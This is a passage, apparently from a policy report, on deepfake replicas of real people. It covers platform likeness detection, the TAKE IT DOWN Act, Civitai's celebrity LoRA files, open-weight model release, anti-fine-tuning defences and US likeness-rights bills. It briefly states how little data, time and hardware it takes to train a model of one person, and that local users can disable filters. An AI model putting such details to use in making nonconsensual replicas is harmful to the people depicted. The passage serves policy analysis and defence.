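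Coverage of voices is newer and patchier than coverage of faces. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice matching as an extra layer meant to make matches more accurate, which suggests that it mainly supports the search for faces. According to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026), YouTube began offering musicians and their representatives a tool that finds AI imitations of their singing on 4 December 2026. Both tools may still miss a case like that of Kenjiro Tsuda, the Japanese actor whose speaking voice an anonymous account imitated.

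YouTube does not appear to have published how many matches the tool has found, how many removals people have requested, or how many of those requests YouTube has granted. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how well the tool works.

Enrolment also raises privacy concerns. YouTube keeps the face video, the template and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they turn the feature off. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* reports that privacy advocates warn such systems could make it normal to hand biometric data to large platforms.

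### Recognising a person and recognising a file

YouTube compares likeness detection to Content ID, its older system for finding copyrighted material, but Content ID looks for matching files rather than a person's likeness. It compares the files' fingerprints, the same kind of code that can be used to find a picture's lost provenance record. A simple picture fingerprint might be a string of 64 bits. The software counts the bits that differ between two fingerprints and treats the pictures as copies if the count is low enough.

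When a woman reports a deepfake of herself, the platform can store the picture's fingerprint and use it to catch resized copies when someone uploads them. But the person who made the deepfake can run the image model again from different random noise. The new picture will have a different fingerprint, so fingerprint matching won't find it. Likeness matching still could, because the picture shows the same face.

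Fingerprinting doesn't need a template of anyone's face, and it can find a reported picture even if the face is hidden. Platforms can share fingerprints without sharing the pictures. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, advises platforms to use fingerprints to stop intimate images from reappearing after removal. It also suggests sharing fingerprints of adults' images with StopNCII.org and those of minors' images with a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so that other platforms can block the same files.

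### How many matches are mistakes

Likeness matching has to find a few replicas among a very large number of unrelated videos. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a platform receives one million uploads, 100 of which contain a replica of a particular actor. The software detects 95 per cent of the replicas and wrongly matches 0.01 per cent of the other videos:

100 × 0.95 = 95 true matches

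999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 100 false matches

About half of the 195 videos on the actor's list would show somebody else, even though the software wrongly flags only one unrelated video in 10,000. An actor with an assistant could manage a list of that length. But Steve Moser, the Florida sheriff's officer whose voice scammers cloned, might have only one replica among the million uploads, and he would have to look through about 100 false matches to find it.

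A stricter threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more replicas. If it cut the false-match rate to 0.001 per cent and detection to 80 per cent, the actor's list would have 80 true matches and about 10 false ones, but 20 replicas would go undetected. The total number of false matches also grows with the number of people enrolled. At the original rate, 10,000 enrolled people would together receive about a million false matches from a million uploads.

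Even a correct face match doesn't show whether a video is AI-generated. YouTube warns that its tool may list genuine footage, such as clips that others have reposted from the person's own channel, and it won't remove such footage under its privacy rules. Software that looks for signs of AI generation can filter out some of these genuine videos, but it makes errors of its own.

A match, like a watermark, cannot show whether the actor agreed to the replica. A registry of permissions could settle some cases. YouTube relies on the enrolled person, who usually knows what they agreed to, and lets the uploader respond with evidence of consent.

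### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

YouTube sets its own rules and could change them, but for sexual images, platforms in the United States also have a legal duty. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate pictures and videos published without the consent of the person in them, whether they are real or "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one.

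Publishing such a forgery of an adult became a crime on 19 May 2025, punishable by up to two years in prison. The prosecution must show, among other things, that the publisher acted knowingly, that the image was not a matter of public concern, and that it caused harm or was meant to. The maximum sentence is three years if the person depicted is a minor. Under the Act, agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

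The duties of platforms took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. A platform must offer a way to request removal, and a request needs four things:

- a signature from the person depicted or their representative
- enough information to find the image
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the person did not consent to its publication
- contact details

Victims can ask a platform to remove an image even if they don't have an account there. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and make reasonable efforts to remove any "known identical copies". The FTC can seek $53,088 for each violation.

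The word "identical" may not cover a cropped copy, and it certainly doesn't cover a new forgery made from the same photograph, so the victim may have to report each one. The Act also doesn't require platforms to search for forgeries that nobody has reported. Platforms could use likeness matching to search for them, and the Act would then set a deadline for removal.

The Act also doesn't cover voice-only replicas or fake videos that aren't sexual, so it would not have helped Tsuda or Moser. The NO FAKES bill would create a notice procedure for digital replicas more generally.

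### Enforcement so far

The FTC first sent letters in May 2026, reminding 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images. The FTC said these companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal. In September, it asked victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act by early December.

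Prosecutors have gone further with the criminal provisions. In April 2026, James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026). 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison. Because that sentence covers all his crimes, it gives little indication of the penalty for publishing a forgery alone.

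In June 2026, US authorities seized the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the sites had published hundreds of thousands of pornographic deepfakes, and the victims included heads of state and legislators.

### Removal of lawful material

A system that removes material quickly on request can also remove lawful material. An adult performer's former partner could claim to represent her and report videos she published herself. A politician could report an embarrassing but genuine photograph that newspapers have good reason to print.

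The Act gives platforms little reason to resist removal requests. A platform that removes an image in good faith, because the circumstances make it look unlawful, is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore advises platforms to remove material unless it is clearly lawful.

A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Let q be the probability that a reported image is lawful, and f the probability that the FTC would penalise the platform for wrongly keeping an unlawful one. The expected penalty for leaving the image online is

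(1 − q) · f · $53,088

If the platform is 95 per cent sure that the image is lawful and f is one in 100, the expected penalty is about $27, which is probably far more than the platform earns from one picture. The Act penalises only a failure to comply reasonably, so a platform with good grounds for refusing has a defence. But establishing those grounds takes staff time, and the platform has only 48 hours.

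Copyright law offers a model for safeguards against wrongful removals. In the United States, if a platform removes an upload over a copyright complaint, the uploader can send a counter-notice to have it restored, and anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint can be liable for damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act provides for neither. In its guide, the FTC asks platforms to tell people what happened to their removal requests, but doesn't mention telling the uploader.

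A counter-notice for intimate images would need different rules from one for songs. If it put the image back online during the dispute, an abuser could use it to prolong the harm. A platform could instead keep the image offline while the dispute is reviewed. Penalties for knowingly false requests would deter fraud without exposing victims to further publication. Checking every requester's identity would also deter fraud, but some victims would be reluctant to send an ID to a site that is hosting sexual images of them.

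YouTube has more safeguards for its own likeness claims. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists the grounds on which an uploader can object:

- the person gave explicit consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
- the video was not altered or made with AI
- the person does not appear in it

The third of these deals with genuine footage, and the last with false matches. A likeness claim also carries no strike against the uploader's channel. These protections depend on how well YouTube reviews disputes, and it has not said how long a review takes, whether a human looks at every dispute or how many disputes succeed. Rijo notes that in November 2025 creators reported having other appeals rejected within minutes.

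Parody is the hardest content to judge, particularly now that politicians can enrol. Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* lists the factors in YouTube's removal policy, including whether a video is realistic, whether viewers are told that it is synthetic, and whether it shows a public figure committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate. Reviewers could disagree over whether a convincing fake of a senator taking a bribe is satire or deception.

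### Any model, but only some places

Likeness matching examines the published video, so it works equally well whichever model produced it, including an open-weight model run at home or one fine-tuned on the person's photographs. It can also help a person who was absent from the training data, because the template comes from their own face video. The removal duty doesn't depend on the model either. Strahler used more than 100 AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). Blocking his victims' likenesses in each of them would have been hopeless, but a platform could have acted on a removal request without knowing which one he used.

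However, likeness detection and removal requests only work if the replica appears somewhere that a cooperative company can search or a victim can see. Strahler made images for a website dedicated to child sexual abuse material, which was very unlikely to run likeness detection. Closing CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com took police work in several countries. The Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France* credits an international cybercrime treaty with enabling the exchange of evidence, the seizures and the arrests. A victim with a removal form could not have closed the sites, and the seizures did not delete the copies that visitors had saved.

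Replicas shared in private messages are hard to find. The FTC counts messaging services among the platforms that the TAKE IT DOWN Act can cover, although the Act excludes email. But a student whose classmates share a deepfake of her in a group chat can't report it until she learns it exists. If the service uses end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants read the messages, it can't search its servers for the picture either.

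A phone call leaves nothing online to take down. The scammers who cloned Moser's voice left a voicemail for one resident without having to upload it to a public site. If they had spoken to the resident live, the resident would have heard the replica before anyone could compare it with a template, and removal within 48 hours would have been far too late.

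## Open-weight release and the sharing of models of real people

After a website removes a replica, its maker can still generate another. If the maker used a hosted service, the company can close the account or change the service, as ByteDance did within days of Pan Tianhong's video. If the maker downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can do neither. Its consent checks, filters and logs run on its own servers and aren't included in the download. The developer can publish a safer version later but can't recall existing copies, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it to reproduce another person. Some developers publish a filter with the weights, but a local user can switch it off as easily as watermark code. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer can't see what people do on their own computers.

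In 2022, OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed sexual pictures from the training data and blocked requests containing celebrities' names. A few months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, with a licence and a filter that users could remove. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals, while models derived from Stable Diffusion became the main tools for it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of releasing the weights, because Stability AI had also trained its model on web pictures with little filtering.

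### Thirty-four thousand models of real people

Once people could fine-tune Stable Diffusion at home, they began to share the results. The most popular place to do so was Civitai, a website for image and video models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, used the site's programming interface to collect every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". It found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, or about 430 times each. Four fifths were LoRA files, small add-ons that let a model reproduce one person's face.

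The researchers then looked more closely at 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger general repository. These models were based on Stable Diffusion or its newer rival, Flux. The researchers left out rarely used models and read the names and descriptions of the rest. A file called "Walter White" counted as a model of Bryan Cranston, who played the character. About 2,080 of the models depicted real people, and 96 per cent of those people were women. Real people were the subject of 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion models and 29 per cent of the Flux models.

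Most of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models depicted film and television actors or musicians, while 14 depicted adult film performers and 13 depicted internet personalities. But uploaders used the celebrity tag loosely. More than 1,100 models with that tag also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials suggest that someone can make such a file from as few as 20 photographs, in 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Such a card is expensive for a home computer but not unusual among people who play games. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not train any models or generate any pictures, so they can't say how convincing the files' output was. Download numbers also don't show how many replicas people made, and the file count leaves out files that people kept to themselves.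 Someone who trains a model on a former partner's photographs has good reason not to publish it, so private individuals probably make up a larger share of the victims than the published files suggest.

Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual images of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. An uploader could therefore advertise a file with innocent sample pictures and tag it "sexy", as 14.5 per cent did. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders. One account had published 975 of the models, but this was less than 3 per cent of the total, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had published only one.

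Money seems to have been a minor motive for most people who shared celebrity models, since all those models together had earned about $1,500 in tips. But users could also commission work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) describes Civitai's bounties, in which a user posts a description, reference pictures and a reward for whoever supplies the content.

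### Civitai's ban and the files that survived it

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai stopped users from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site paused card payments from 23 May 2025, so users could no longer buy its currency or start new memberships.

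That month, Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company attributed the decision partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had just become law, but it covers published images, not the models that make them. A competitor, Tensor.Art, also restricted celebrity models "temporarily" and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. In July, Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) cites this block from a list of closures under the country's Online Safety Act.

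Card companies could act faster than any legislature because Civitai depended on them for its income. They have much less influence over people who share files for free. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models, and users organised on Discord, a chat service, to save them. Many of the models ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people in it, but Kamachee and colleagues note that some files stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Another website exists specifically to archive what Civitai deletes.

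The 5,000 rescued files are equal in number to about one-seventh of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban probably made ready-made models harder to find, at least for a time. It did much less for people whose likenesses nobody had shared publicly, because anyone with 20 photographs of a person could still train a model.

### Shared voices

In 2023, members of a Discord server called AI Hub exchanged models that turned one person's singing into a famous singer's voice. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, asked Discord to close the server and identify some of its users. It based its complaint on copyright in the labels' recordings. Copyright does not cover the voice itself, so a private person whose voice someone had shared could not have made the same complaint unless they owned a recording.

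In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model that could generate long conversations in cloned voices. Within weeks the company disabled the code repository, saying that people had used the tool in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose. By then others had copied the code and weights, and they went on sharing them.

Closing a collection of voice models also achieves less than it did in 2023. Users then had to train a model on recordings of each singer, so a shared file saved others a good deal of work. A zero-shot model needs only a short clip of the voice, so its users don't need a shared file for each singer.

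### How release choices affect misuse

Kamachee and colleagues argue that misuse depends heavily on what developers do before publishing the weights. They counted fine-tuned models on Civitai for three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered adult pictures out of the training data for version 2 but, after users complained, appears to have included them again for the next generation, SDXL.

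| Base model | Fine-tuned models with a sexual tag | Sexual models for each non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The number of sexual models fell from 37,075 to 186, but the ratios imply that non-sexual models fell almost as steeply, from about 76,000 to 900. People hardly used version 2 at all. Some users said they abandoned it because it couldn't generate nudity, so filtering may have caused the wider decline too. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models is still the fairer measure, and it fell by about 60 per cent. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed.

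They found a similar concentration in video. For the ten most popular families of open-weight video models, they counted search results on Civitai, six Reddit forums and an archive site. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62 per cent of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive site, compared with 41 per cent of the non-sexual ones. These counts include all sexual content, so they only roughly indicate how often people use a model to make replicas without consent. Wan's share of finished videos on Civitai was about the same for sexual content (94 per cent) and non-sexual content (91 per cent).

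Alibaba's technical report contains one sentence on filtering inappropriate training data, so either the filter was weak or users restored what it had removed. None of the ten developers reported making their models unlearn sexual content, releasing them in stages or testing what they could do after fine-tuning. The researchers wrote to all ten, but only CogVideoX's developers replied.

A company that keeps its model's weights private may still fail to prevent misuse. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 7,751 sexualised images in one hour, many of them edited from photographs of real people. Because xAI hosted the chatbot, it could still change the service afterwards.

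### Leaving people out of the training data

A developer could apply the same kind of filter to people. If it removed every captioned picture of an actor before training, his name would not produce his face, even in a downloaded copy. But users could still supply the face or voice themselves, so, like erasure, this would mainly stop casual requests for celebrities from working.

Filtering sexual pictures out of the training data may protect more people than filtering out particular faces. A sexual deepfake combines a particular face with a naked body. A developer can't list every face that someone might add, but it can leave out the nudity, which makes the deepfake harder to produce whoever the victim is. Users can train the missing ability back in, and Kamachee and colleagues say only that filtering makes misuse harder. Filtering nudity also does nothing against fake advertisements or cloned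 voices on the telephone.

### Weights that resist a new face

A more ambitious approach is to publish weights that are hard to fine-tune on a chosen subject. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, introduced this idea for image models under the name immunisation. Let θ be the weights to be published, φ the weights that a later user will train, and F that user's training loss on pictures of the blocked subject. IMMA looks for the θ that solves

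maximise F(θ, φ*), where φ* = the φ that minimises F(θ, φ)

The inner problem represents a user who does as well as possible from a given starting point. The outer problem makes that starting point a bad one for the user. Solving the inner problem fully each time would take too long, so the software alternates between one training step as the user and one step against them.

Zheng and Yeh first tested whether IMMA could stop a model from relearning erased objects. Without IMMA, a short round of LoRA training on 20 pictures raised the average share of recognisable images of an erased object from 1.3 to 45.5 per cent. With IMMA, the share after training was 2.2 per cent. But IMMA also made the model worse at generating other objects, and the share of recognisable images for nine other kinds of object fell from 70.6 to 49.3 per cent.

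The results for new subjects were weaker. Zheng and Yeh used four to six photographs of each of ten things, such as a purse and a motorbike, but no faces. Against DreamBooth, IMMA reduced the similarity between the generated pictures and the subject by an average of only 12 per cent, and it increased the similarity for a chair and a lighthouse. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger resistance than IMMA for objects, artistic styles and sexual content, with less harm to what the model should still be able to learn.

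In *Perturb a Model, Not an Image*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested their method, APDM, on faces. They show that simply training a model to do badly on one person's photographs and well on everyone else's fails to converge, because the two goals pull the weights in conflicting directions. APDM gives the model a clearer target by pairing each photograph of the person with a generated picture of somebody else. Its protection loss rewards the model for predicting noise better than the original model does on the generated picture, and worse on the photograph.

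APDM also rehearses the fine-tuning it is meant to prevent. It copies the current weights θ to θ′ and trains the copy on the person's photographs for 20 steps, using the DreamBooth loss P:

θ′ ← θ′ − γ·∇P(θ′)

After each step it works out which change to the copy would best restore the protection. It then applies the sum of all 20 changes to the real weights:

θ ← θ − γ·Σ∇Q(θ′)

Here ∇ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and γ is the size of a step. The cycle repeats 800 times and takes about nine hours on one workstation graphics card.

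The researchers used APDM to protect Stable Diffusion 1.5 against learning particular people, then fine-tuned it with DreamBooth on four unaltered photographs of each person. The similarity between generated and real pictures was 0.14, compared with 0.70 for an unprotected model. Anti-DreamBooth, which alters the photographs instead of the model, reduced it only to 0.53, or to 0.695 when just one photograph in the set was altered. APDM also worked on photographs it had not seen during protection, with similarity between 0.16 and 0.20. The researchers measured similarity with a general network, not a face recogniser, and the generated pictures were much worse in quality. APDM may therefore degrade the picture more than it changes the face, though the protected person benefits in either case.

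The protected model was slightly worse at following prompts but could still learn a cat, a sneaker and a pair of glasses. The comparison did not include another person's face, which is the harder case because a model that cannot learn any person's face would be useless to people who want pictures of themselves.

In principle, APDM meets all three conditions for lasting protection. It stays in a downloaded copy, it is built to withstand fine-tuning, and it can protect someone who was never in the training data. But the developer needs photographs of each person before release. Protecting one person takes nine hours, so protecting 10,000 would occupy one graphics card for about ten years, and nobody knows how much of the model would still work afterwards.

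### Editing shared LoRA files

A platform that hosts LoRA files can change them before anyone downloads them. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who want to share a model of themselves but prevent uses such as pornography. The owner names the unwanted concept, and a language model supplies synonyms and opposites. The software then edits the file so that the unwanted words have the same effect on the picture as their opposites, while a penalty keeps other changes small. The edit needs no photographs and takes about 14 seconds.

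The researchers tested how well the edit blocked nudity by applying it to two add-ons for artistic styles on three base models. For one add-on, the edit lowered the score from nudity-detection software from 0.63–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. On one base model, combining the edited add-on with another for changing people's clothes raised the score from 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.70 for the same combination without the edit. The researchers also edited add-ons for a cat and for Donald Trump, but did not report nudity scores for those.

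LoRAShield enforces the conditions set by someone who has agreed to share their likeness. It does not help a woman whose former partner uploads a model of her, because he won't ask the platform to restrict it. A platform could apply LoRAShield's edit to every model of a person without the uploader's agreement. Editing all 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai would have taken less than six days at 14 seconds each. But the uploader would still have the original file, and Chen and colleagues accept that a determined user could generate pictures with an edited file and train a new model on them.

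### The argument over openness

Kamachee and colleagues do not want to prohibit open-weight models, whose benefits they say include safety research and a wider distribution of power. Open weights have also helped research on consent. Outsiders found that a model still drew Taylor Swift after she had apparently been erased from it completely, which they could not have done by only typing prompts into a company's website.

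People who have lost their voice have a personal interest in open-weight models. Someone with motor neurone disease may want to speak every day with a voice cloned from old family videos. A model on their own computer works without a subscription, keeps the recordings private and can't disappear when a company drops the product, as OpenAI dropped Sora. Hosted services can also meet this need. The US congresswoman Jennifer Wexton, who could no longer speak clearly because of illness, addressed the House of Representatives in 2024 with a voice clone from ElevenLabs. But she depended on one company's willingness to make it. A speech model that resisted learning any new voice would be unusable for such people, while one that blocked only listed voices would still work for them.

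Open weights also let small companies build dubbing or audiobook software without renting a model from a competitor. ZONOS3-Mini came close to the commercial services in voice similarity, so customers unhappy with those services' prices or rules can use it instead, as can people the services have banned for misuse.

The case for restriction begins with the harm to people whose faces end up in LoRA files. They gained nothing from the release and had no say in it, and the developer cannot undo it for them. Developers often answer that holding back one model is pointless while others are available. Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles still matter, especially because many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite a finding that legal sales rose by 11 to 14 per cent when search engines removed links to pirated material. The comparison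 is imperfect, since a frustrated pirate can buy the film, while a boy who wants to humiliate a classmate has no lawful alternative and might either give up or try harder.

The developers' answer is stronger for some releases than for others. One more voice cloner that needs a few seconds of audio adds little to what anyone can already download. The first open model to produce convincing video of a stranger from one photograph would add a great deal, so its developer has more reason to wait. Kamachee and colleagues recommend first offering a new model, and fine-tuning of it, as a hosted service, and publishing the weights only after seeing how people misuse it. They concede that this is harder for a university group than for a large company, because hosting a model means paying for servers and monitoring requests.

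## Likeness-rights statutes and whom they make liable

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer control how people use them, but a legislature can still make someone liable for the result. Depending on the statute, that may be the person who publishes a replica, the platform that hosts it, the maker of the tool, or the studio or employer that had the subject sign a contract. The choice matters because an anonymous account holder may be impossible to find and unable to pay damages, while a platform is easier to find and has more resources.

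In the United States, these statutes build on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. A company that prints an actor's face on a cereal box without permission takes something the actor could have sold. Every state recognises some version of the right, according to the law blog Byte Back, but the versions differ widely. The traditional right mostly helps celebrities against advertisers. It does much less for private people whose faces have no market value, or against replicas that aren't used to sell anything. Tennessee's earlier law, for instance, covered only advertising uses, as Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024) explains.

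Tennessee replaced the state's earlier likeness-rights law with the ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024. The NO FAKES bill, S. 4591, would create a similar federal right. Both measures cover everyone, famous or not, and can make a tool's maker liable as well as its user.

### The publisher

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), or ELVIS Act, lets people sue anyone who publishes or performs their voice or likeness knowing that the use is unauthorised. Its definition of "voice" includes simulations and does not mention computers, so read literally it also covers a human impressionist. A violation is also a Class A misdemeanour, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

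The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) covers only digital replicas, which it defines as newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representations that are readily identifiable as a particular person. The replica must depict a performance that the person never gave, or a real one whose fundamental character someone has changed. Impressionists and cartoons therefore fall outside the bill. A replica that its maker never shares also falls outside it, because the bill forbids only making replicas available to the public.

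That last limit matters for Steve Moser, the Florida sheriff's officer whose voice scammers cloned. A voicemail left for one resident is probably not "public", so he might have no claim under the bill even if police found the callers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its main sponsors, has defended the bill as a tool against online scams. The bill would help against a fake advertisement on a video site, but fraud law is better suited to scam telephone calls.

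A publisher who isn't a platform is liable only if they actually knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Someone who shares a convincing fake believing it is real has not broken the rule, and can avoid liability by taking it down promptly once they learn it is fake. Labelling a replica as AI-generated is not a defence.

A successful claimant receives either the fixed sum listed in the table or their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is larger.

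| Defendant | For each work containing a replica | For each unlawful tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A company that isn't a platform | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| A platform that tried in good faith to meet its duties | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| A platform that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |

Fixed sums spare private people from having to prove what their voice is worth. If an American had run the TikTok account that imitated the Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda, damages for its 180 videos, at $5,000 each, would total $900,000. A court could add punitive damages for malice or fraud, and would have to order a losing defendant to pay the claimant's legal fees.

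The Senate Judiciary Committee added a defence for accidental lookalikes. It applies if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the real person either isn't publicly known or has a voice or likeness with no commercial value. A well-known broadcaster such as David Greene, the former NPR host who thought he heard himself in Google's NotebookLM, could therefore still sue over an accidental resemblance. Google would have to argue instead that the voice isn't readily identifiable as Greene's, or that it belongs to an actor who authorised its use.

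### After death

Under the NO FAKES bill, the right to a person's voice and likeness passes to their heirs for ten years. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they have made authorised public use of either in the previous two years and register with the Copyright Office. Keeping an old recording on sale counts as use, so a singer's estate should have no trouble renewing, but the right to most private people's voices would lapse after ten years.

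In Tennessee, the right also lasts ten years and then continues until someone proves two years without commercial use. It has no final end date, so an estate that keeps selling records could hold it indefinitely. Under the federal bill, the right of Elvis Presley's estate would end in 2047, 70 years after his death, if the estate registered in time and kept renewing.

California's AB 1836, which took effect at the start of 2025, covers only the dead. It requires permission to use their digital replicas in a film, programme or sound recording, and sets minimum damages of $10,000. The protection lasts 70 years after death. It applies to people such as Elvis Presley, whose identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death, and therefore excludes most people.

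### Other publisher laws

Byte Back counts eight states with laws specific to digital replicas: Arkansas, California, Illinois, Montana, New York, Tennessee, Utah and Washington. Some protect mainly performers or the dead, and others cover any identifiable person. Washington also extended its criminal impersonation law in 2025 to people who knowingly pass off a forged digital likeness as genuine in order to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone. That approach suits Moser's case better than a property right, since it depends on the caller's intent, not on how many people heard the voice.

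New York's newest statute requires advertisers to disclose the use of a "synthetic performer". It is not a likeness law, because the term covers only invented performers whom nobody would recognise as a real one.

Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to put protection against replicas into copyright law. Its draft would let anyone, not only artists, object to the publication of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. The protection would last until 50 years after death and would exempt satire and parody. The draft was to take effect on 31 March 2026. The proposal resembles the NO FAKES bill more than ordinary copyright, because a person doesn't have to create anything to have the right.

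### The platform

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from most claims over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The NO FAKES bill classifies the new right it would create as intellectual property, which would expose platforms to claims. The bill then protects platforms that meet certain conditions.

For a site that mainly hosts users' uploads, such as YouTube, the procedure would work like this:

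1. The site registers an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints.
2. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the material. The notice must include a good-faith statement that the replica is unauthorised and that none of the exceptions for news, satire and similar uses applies.
3. The site removes the material as soon as is technically and practically feasible, and tells both sides.
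4. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the material and removes matching copies that people upload later.
5. The uploader can send a counter-notice. The site may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues.

A platform becomes liable only after it has received such a notice or a court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one. Search engines, app stores, cloud storage companies and others can register an agent to get similar treatment without the fingerprint duty. All of these services except search engines must also have a policy of closing repeat offenders' accounts.

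The bill's fingerprint duty reaches only matching copies uploaded after the site has processed a notice. The bill defines a fingerprint as an identifier so specific to one piece of material that a false match is practically impossible, so it would miss a new video of the same person. Finding the new video would take likeness matching, which the bill doesn't require, and the bill expressly rejects any general duty to monitor. Inserra (2026), in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the duty more broadly, as one to filter out all present and future content containing the replica.

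A person who wants to sue the uploader also needs the uploader's name. The bill lets them ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders the platform to identify the account holder. They must submit their notice and a sworn statement that they will use the information only to protect their rights. This might be the most useful provision in the bill for someone like Tsuda, who faces an anonymous account.

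### The maker of the tool

Tool liability is liability for distributing a tool that can make a replica, even if somebody else uses it to make one. The ELVIS Act applies to anyone who makes available software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The distributor must also know that the individual did not authorise making that photograph, voice or likeness available.

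The corresponding clause of the NO FAKES bill covers a product or service that meets any one of three conditions:

- its primary design is to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation
- it has little commercially significant use apart from that
- its supplier, or a partner acting with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for that purpose

The three conditions closely follow the rule in American copyright law against devices for breaking copy protection. The bill also contains a safe harbour, under which someone who distributes any other kind of tool is not liable, directly or indirectly, for the replicas that users publish with it.

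Applied to four cases, the two clauses probably give these results:

| Case | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|
| General open-weight voice model | Probably not liable | Not liable, unless marketed for copying named people |
| LoRA file of one named actress | Liable, if the uploader knows she did not agree | Liable, with the same condition |
| Site hosting that file | Liable once it knows | Usually liable only if it ignores a notice |
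| "Nudification" app | Uncertain | Probably not liable under the tool clause |

Qwen3-TTS, Alibaba's open-weight speech model, copies the voice of whomever the user chooses. Its developers had no specific person in mind, so the federal clause doesn't cover them and the safe harbour applies. They would lose that protection if they advertised the model as a way to copy a named film star without her permission.

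The Tennessee wording is less clear. "A particular, identifiable individual" could mean one person whom the tool exists to copy, or any person at all, since every voice clone is of somebody in particular. Chambers observes that the clause extends to developers and platforms. Even on the broad reading, a claimant would have to show that cloning was the model's primary function, when many people use such models for ordinary speech in a stock voice. The claimant would also have to show that the developer knew a particular person had not agreed, and a developer cannot know whom a stranger will clone on a laptop. These are good defences, but a developer would have to argue them in court, whereas the federal bill settles the matter explicitly.

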